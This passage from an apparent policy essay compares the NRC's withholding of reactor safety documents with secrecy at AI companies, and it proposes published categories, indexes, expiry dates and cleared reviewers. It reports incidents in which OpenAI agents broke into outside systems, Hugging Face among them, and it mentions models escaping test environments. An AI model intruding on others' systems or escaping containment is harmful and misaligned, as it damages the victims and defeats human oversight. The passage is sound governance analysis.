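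The American state laws would not have required OpenAI to tell the website's owner that its model had broken in. The breach was probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even for a critical incident, the three acts require the developer to notify only state officials, or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger.

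By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. Some of those organisations may never have noticed the incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and would support a legal duty to do so, because companies should not be making all these decisions themselves. Anthropic said it was also open to such a duty.

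Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, but no general federal duty to do so exists yet. The Australian government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Such a law would need to specify who must receive a report and how quickly, because OpenAI's email went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

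## How far does the nuclear record apply to AI developers?

Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear history, but mostly from the history of the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, treaties and power plants. Several discuss secrecy and reach different conclusions. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, and concluded that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord argued that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project shows how little time even wartime security would gain for a leading AI team. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warned that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

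Hatz's review mentions the NRC only as a possible model for an AI regulator. None of the 43 works, as she describes them, examines the documents that the NRC withdrew from public view after 2001. Nobody else seems to have published a comparison between those withdrawals and secrecy about AI developers, so specialists have not yet had the chance to find the mistakes in the one made here.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that Congress could let officials classify dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. Under the Act, information on nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the government last applied this power to privately produced information in 2001. Mark and Scher expect trouble with enforcement,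 because AI research may need only widely available computers, whereas a bomb needs rare materials. They also expect trouble in court, because an order not to publish research is a prior restraint, which American judges allow only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the same doctrine to AI models and what they produce. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had no access to classified files. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, which is the strongest form of the mosaic theory. Zhang and Henderson think a model that assembled bomb instructions from public sources might break the law in the same way. But they doubt that restricting information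 is the right tool once many people can use such models.

These proposals concern knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, whereas the documents the NRC withheld mostly concerned whether a particular plant was safe and well guarded. Withholding them took away the public's chance to notice that a company or its regulator was failing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) touches on this problem. It warns that secrecy can leave facts and policies without enough debate or checking, and cites the Cold War panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past controls on national security information as a subject that researchers should study. Its examples are how the Manhattan Project kept its secrets and how governments stop former spies from defecting, which concern how secrecy succeeded rather than what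 it hid.

### What carries over

The most basic lesson is that one document often contains both safety and security information, as the flood prediction at Oconee did. AI companies have many documents like this. For example, a report that a model can get out of a closed network interests both the model's customers and hackers.

Safety and security information probably overlap more for AI than for reactors. A plant's guards have little to do with its cooling pumps, so an engineer can usually write about one without mentioning the other. But a model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous because of that skill, whether a criminal directs it or it acts unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Almost any serious safety finding about such a model is therefore also a security finding, which gives a company a reasonable argument for withholding it.

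Loose tests for secrecy also lead to wide use. Under the NRC's 2004 test, staff withheld new fire protection papers that nobody had read. California's wording is stricter, because a developer may redact only what is "necessary" on one of four grounds. But together those grounds touch most of what a frontier developer does, and the company itself judges what is necessary. The NRC loosened its test in the years after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so fear explains part of what happened there. AI companies have had no such shock, but worry about competitors could have much the same effect.

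Withholding whole documents also hides failures unrelated to the sensitive information, as it hid the supervisors' mistake at Erwin. Suppose an AI company withholds a 20-page report on a failed test because two pages describe its network. If another page records that managers ignored three warnings from their engineers, that page stays private too, and nobody outside the company would have a reason to ask for it.

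Who marks the document also matters. Nuclear Fuel Services had marked some of the papers about its own spill, and at Oconee the office that let Duke's deadline slip also decided that the letters about the deadline were sensitive. Nobody proved in either case that someone used a marking to hide a fault, but the markings still concealed the faults, with people mostly following the rules. An AI developer writes the report, marks it and answers to investors who will read whatever it publishes, so it has more reason than the NRC to mark too much as sensitive. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on unpublished work at AI companies, accepts that they should keep some safety findings private, but calls for better ways to tell these from "unjustified hoarding".

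### Where AI companies differ from reactor owners

Most of what the public learned about Oconee came from the NRC's own files, through FOIA requests, a lawsuit and an engineer who wrote to Congress. FOIA does not apply to private companies, and an AI regulator may never receive the equivalent documents.

Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, filed a FOIA request for the secret federal framework for reviewing AI models and sued, and the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed, but a request for a developer's internal test report would produce nothing if no agency had a copy. The nuclear record therefore probably understates how long an AI company could hide a failure. California requires developers to keep the full text of what they redact, but only for five years,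 whereas the NRC kept its fire protection papers from the public for more than ten.

Reactors also have inspectors on site and a written licence. The inspector stationed at Oconee found the evidence that the flood wall was too low, and he could call it a violation because the plant had promised in writing to withstand a certain flood. A frontier developer in the United States has no resident inspector and writes its own safety framework. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compared auditing in several industries. At nuclear plants, public bodies judge the results of cybersecurity audits and check the auditors, while private parties carried out most steps of AI auditing in 2024. Inspectors don't catch everything, as the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom showed, but the public has a stronger claim to see safety information when nobody inspects on its behalf.

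The public also has fewer ways to ask AI developers for information. Neighbours of a nuclear plant can request a hearing when the NRC changes its licence, and the secrecy at Erwin was a scandal partly because it denied residents that right. No American law gives anyone the right to a hearing before a company releases a model. The people a model might harm could live anywhere, and what the company publishes may be their only notice of the risk.

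The threat of theft, however, gives AI developers a better case than the NRC ever had for secrecy about how they guard their weights and train their models. Someone who steals a reactor's security plan must still carry out the attack, but someone who steals a model's weights has the model. Few people seem to have wanted to attack an American reactor, while rival companies and foreign governments would all like a frontier model. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points to extensive evidence of Chinese efforts to steal from the companies that build them. A RAND study of how to protect weights concluded that if models improve quickly, adequate security will require immediate investment, well beyond its current course. The threat of theft does not justify hiding that a model failed a safety test or that its developer took weeks to report a break-in, because that information would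 not let a thief run the model.

Programmers can also often repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, whereas Duke and the NRC argued for years about the height of a wall. That favours a short delay in publication over permanent withholding. Nuclear law already contains this principle, since the SGI category, as Cyr and Reyes described it in 2005, covered weaknesses in a plant's security that the plant had "not yet" corrected. Some AI weaknesses are harder to repair. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, and a company cannot recall weights it has published. In those cases the delay should last until the other companies have had a fair chance to respond, and sometimes longer.

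Models also become obsolete faster than reactors. Oconee may run until 2054, so a 20-year-old report on its flood wall still describes a working plant. Developers replace their leading models within months. A report published after two years may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses, in which case most of the danger and most of the benefit of publishing it are gone.

### Three documents under the nuclear rules

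Suppose an official screens three of a developer's documents the way the NRC screened papers about power plants. The official has a thief in mind as the attacker for the first document, someone trying to make a pathogen for the second, and a hacker for the third.

- **A 40-page plan for protecting a model's weights.** Five pages describe general policy, such as who is responsible and how often outside experts test the defences. The other 35 contain network layouts, alarm settings and the names of people with access.
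- **A 30-page report on a biology test.** Four pages give the result, which is that the model crossed the company's danger threshold. Six explain the method, and 20 reproduce the questions and the model's answers.
- **A 10-page timeline of an intrusion by one of the company's agents.** Four pages cover what the agent reached and when the company told the victim. Two cover how long the company's staff took to notice. The last four describe the technical steps, including a flaw that the victim has not yet repaired.

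The table shows what the public would see. Another official could draw some of the lines differently.

| Document | Screening whole documents, under either test | Line-by-line redaction, 2002 test | Line-by-line redaction, 2004 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection plan (40 pages) | Nothing | 5 pages of general policy | The same 5 pages |
| Biology test (30 pages) | Nothing | 10 pages: the method and the result | 6 pages: the method only |
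| Intrusion timeline (10 pages) | Nothing | 6 pages: what the agent reached, when the staff noticed, when the victim heard | 4 pages: what the agent reached and when the victim heard |
| Total (80 pages) | 0 | 21 | 15 |

Each document has some pages that any sensible official would withhold, so the public gets nothing if officials screen whole documents. But the 2002 guidance asked staff to consider blacking out details or rewriting a paper, so a conscientious official might have released more than the first column suggests.

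The choice of test affects only six pages, but outsiders would want those six most. News that a model crossed a threshold would help a would-be poisoner a little by telling him which model to try. That is probably not the clear and significant benefit that the 2002 test requires, but it plainly meets the 2004 test, because the news could be useful. The same is true of the two pages on how slowly the staff noticed the intrusion, which could help a hacker estimate how long he would have inside the company's systems. Anyone judging the company's competence would also want to know how long detection took, much as outside engineers wanted Duke's timetable for a meltdown.

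After the victim repairs the flaw, an official using the 2002 test could release the last four pages of the timeline. The NRC did something similar in 2002, when it put corrected weaknesses from mock attacks back on its website. An official using the 2004 test could keep withholding those four pages, because someone else might have the same flaw.

Line-by-line review might not help much if these documents reached a federal agency and somebody requested them under FOIA. All 80 pages might qualify as confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court defined more broadly in 2019. Redaction protects the public only if the law limits the grounds for it. The old competitive harm test, though flawed, set such a limit.

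Under current California law, the public would probably get something like the five policy pages, in the company's published framework, and a summary of the biology result. It would have no right to see any of the timeline.

### Which disclosure rules would have helped

A law could list the kinds of information that developers may withhold and leave everything else open to publication. The list might include the layout of systems that hold weights, unrepaired flaws, and specific steps for making a pathogen. At Erwin, a list like this would have covered the pipes and the movements of uranium but not the supervisors' mistake or the notice of hearing rights. It would also have ruled out the NRC's ten-year default on fire protection papers. It would have helped much less at Oconee, because a flood prediction fits a reasonable infrastructure category such as CEII.

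At a minimum, the list should be public. The NRC marked its 2004 policy on Erwin "Official Use Only", so people could not object to a rule they had never seen. The federal government is now repeating this mistake with its framework for reviewing AI models. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework, and others may not volunteer for reviews because they know too little about them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A rule that only large companies have read also gives them a head start on complying with it.

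De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds a better model in export controls. For decades the government has published the thresholds that decide whether a product needs review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A columnist at Semafor makes the best argument for the White House: the reviews give the government early warning of offensive hacking abilities that it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide test questions and some results, but a weak one to hide the threshold that triggers a review.

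People who want tighter security will object that written categories go out of date. The NRC took more than three and a half years to finish its SGI rule, and a new kind of AI danger could appear and spread much faster. Mark and Scher estimate that a federal agency may need up to 208 days just to get approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions. A law could address this by letting officials protect a new kind of information immediately for, say, six months, as long as they announce the category and then either write a proper rule or let the protection lapse.

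A published index of withheld documents would have done the most good at Erwin, at very little risk. A single line giving the date of the February 2007 order, the company's name and the 20-day deadline would have let residents ask for a hearing without learning anything about naval fuel. An index would also have revealed the withheld fire protection papers, which the Union of Concerned Scientists took almost ten years to discover, and given Congressman Markey in 2001 the list he waited three years for. For an AI developer, each entry could give the date, general subject, ground for withholding, number of pages and date of the next review.

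The security objection is that even a title reveals information. If a company lists a report on "escape from test environment", a hacker knows what to look for. But in the Diablo Canyon case, the NRC was willing to publish even the title of a study of an airliner hitting a field of casks. A company could also use broad headings and leave out the name of an affected product until its owner fixes it.

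Expiry dates would have mattered most at Oconee between 2007 and 2012. If the markings had lapsed after a year unless someone studied the threat, the staff would have had to do that study or release the letters while Duke's deadline was slipping. Cyr and Reyes described a FOIA exemption that already works like this, letting agencies withhold enforcement records that could interfere with a case, but normally only until the case ends. At Oconee, the NRC relied on a neighbouring exemption, which covers danger to life and has no time limit.

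For AI developers, it would often be better to end secrecy after a particular event than on a fixed date. A company could publish the technical steps of an intrusion once the victim has repaired the flaw, and a security test once it has replaced the system it tested. Some information should have no automatic expiry, since instructions for making a pathogen will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. For that information, periodic review is better, with someone giving a reason each time for keeping it secret. Even these reviews can become routine. FERC is allowed to renew its five-year CEII designations, and busy officials will find renewal easier than release.

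Cleared reviewers with the right to publish their conclusions have the best record in the nuclear cases, though that record is short. The National Academies told the public that fuel pools were vulnerable without explaining how to attack them. A similar panel at Oconee could have reported in 2010 that the flood wall was too low and the repairs were late, leaving out the depth of the water. At Diablo Canyon, cleared experts could have checked whether the NRC's staff had left out attacks that would mainly contaminate land. Reviewers of an AI developer would need control over their own text, except for information in listed categories, or the company could suppress criticism.

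Every extra reader is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and AI reviewers may be harder to replace than nuclear ones because most experts work for the companies. Governments have accepted such risks before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nearly all states told international inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. A location is much less sensitive than the inner workings of a frontier model, but reviewers don't need to see those to check a biology result or an intrusion timeline, and they could read the documents on the company's premises.

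A ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment would probably have made the least difference. The executive order on classified information has long included such a ban, but it is hard to enforce because officials can nearly always give another reason for secrecy. At both Erwin and Oconee, officials could cite guidance that supported the markings.

The idea works better as a rule about procedure. Nobody could approve a redaction in a report on their own work, and each redaction would need a written sentence saying what harm the passage could do. The second requirement follows the classification order, which covers only information whose release could cause damage that the official "is able to identify or describe". Under such a rule, the NRC could hardly have kept the distance between a dam and a plant secret in the 2011 dam report. The security objection is that this wastes time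 in an emergency, so companies could redact first and write the sentence within 30 days.

### The case for locking down the companies

Someone could accept all of these rules for reactors and still reject them for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opens *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, with an argument among physicists on the eve of the Second World War. Szilard and his friends wanted to continue fission research without publishing it, so that the Nazis would not learn how to make a bomb. Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies are behaving like Bohr. He expects that, on their present course, the labs in San Francisco and London will in effect be China's leading AI labs, because China will take what they produce.

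The best evidence for this side is a single measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The paper reporting it was one of several on fission that scientists held back, according to a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote. Most readers would have taken it for ordinary physics, but the Americans learned from it that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. An official in 1940 who followed a rule to publish when in doubt might well have released the paper.

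No list of categories drawn up in advance would reliably catch a fact like that. AI may also make the mosaic theory more plausible than it was in 2005, since a capable model can search everything a company has published for connections that a human analyst would miss.

These are serious arguments, but they apply mainly to research methods. Szilard's group hid a finding about how to build a reactor. The nearest equivalent today is a training technique, which none of the rules above would require a company to publish. The rules cover what a model can do, what went wrong and whom the company told. *Lock Down the Labs* and the graphite measurement give no reason to hide that information, except where describing a result would reveal the technique.

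Advocates of tighter security also rely on disclosure. War on the Rocks repeats the judgment of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, that the leading companies are "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", which comes from a 2025 report written with extraordinary inside access. If the companies could have suppressed every sign of weak security on the ground that it would help thieves, the campaign for stronger security would have lost some of its best evidence. Publicity similarly helped to save the NRC's mock attacks in 1998.

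Very strict secrecy also has drawbacks for security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that scientists at Los Alamos lived in government housing behind fences while officials monitored their communications, and Soviet spies still got in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that comparable rules would severely affect AI companies' recruitment, staff retention and speed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of how spying affected the early bomb programmes, warns that measures against spies could backfire if they drive scientists out of the more conscientious projects.

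But the same study concludes that even the slight speedup from spying may have mattered strategically, so the advocates of secrecy may be right about one group of documents. These are test results that would show a rival how far ahead the leader is or hint that a new method works. A company could reasonably withhold them for some months, until rivals have caught up or the method has become common knowledge. It should still have to list them in the index and show them to a cleared reviewer, because otherwise it could withhold any inconvenient result on the same grounds.
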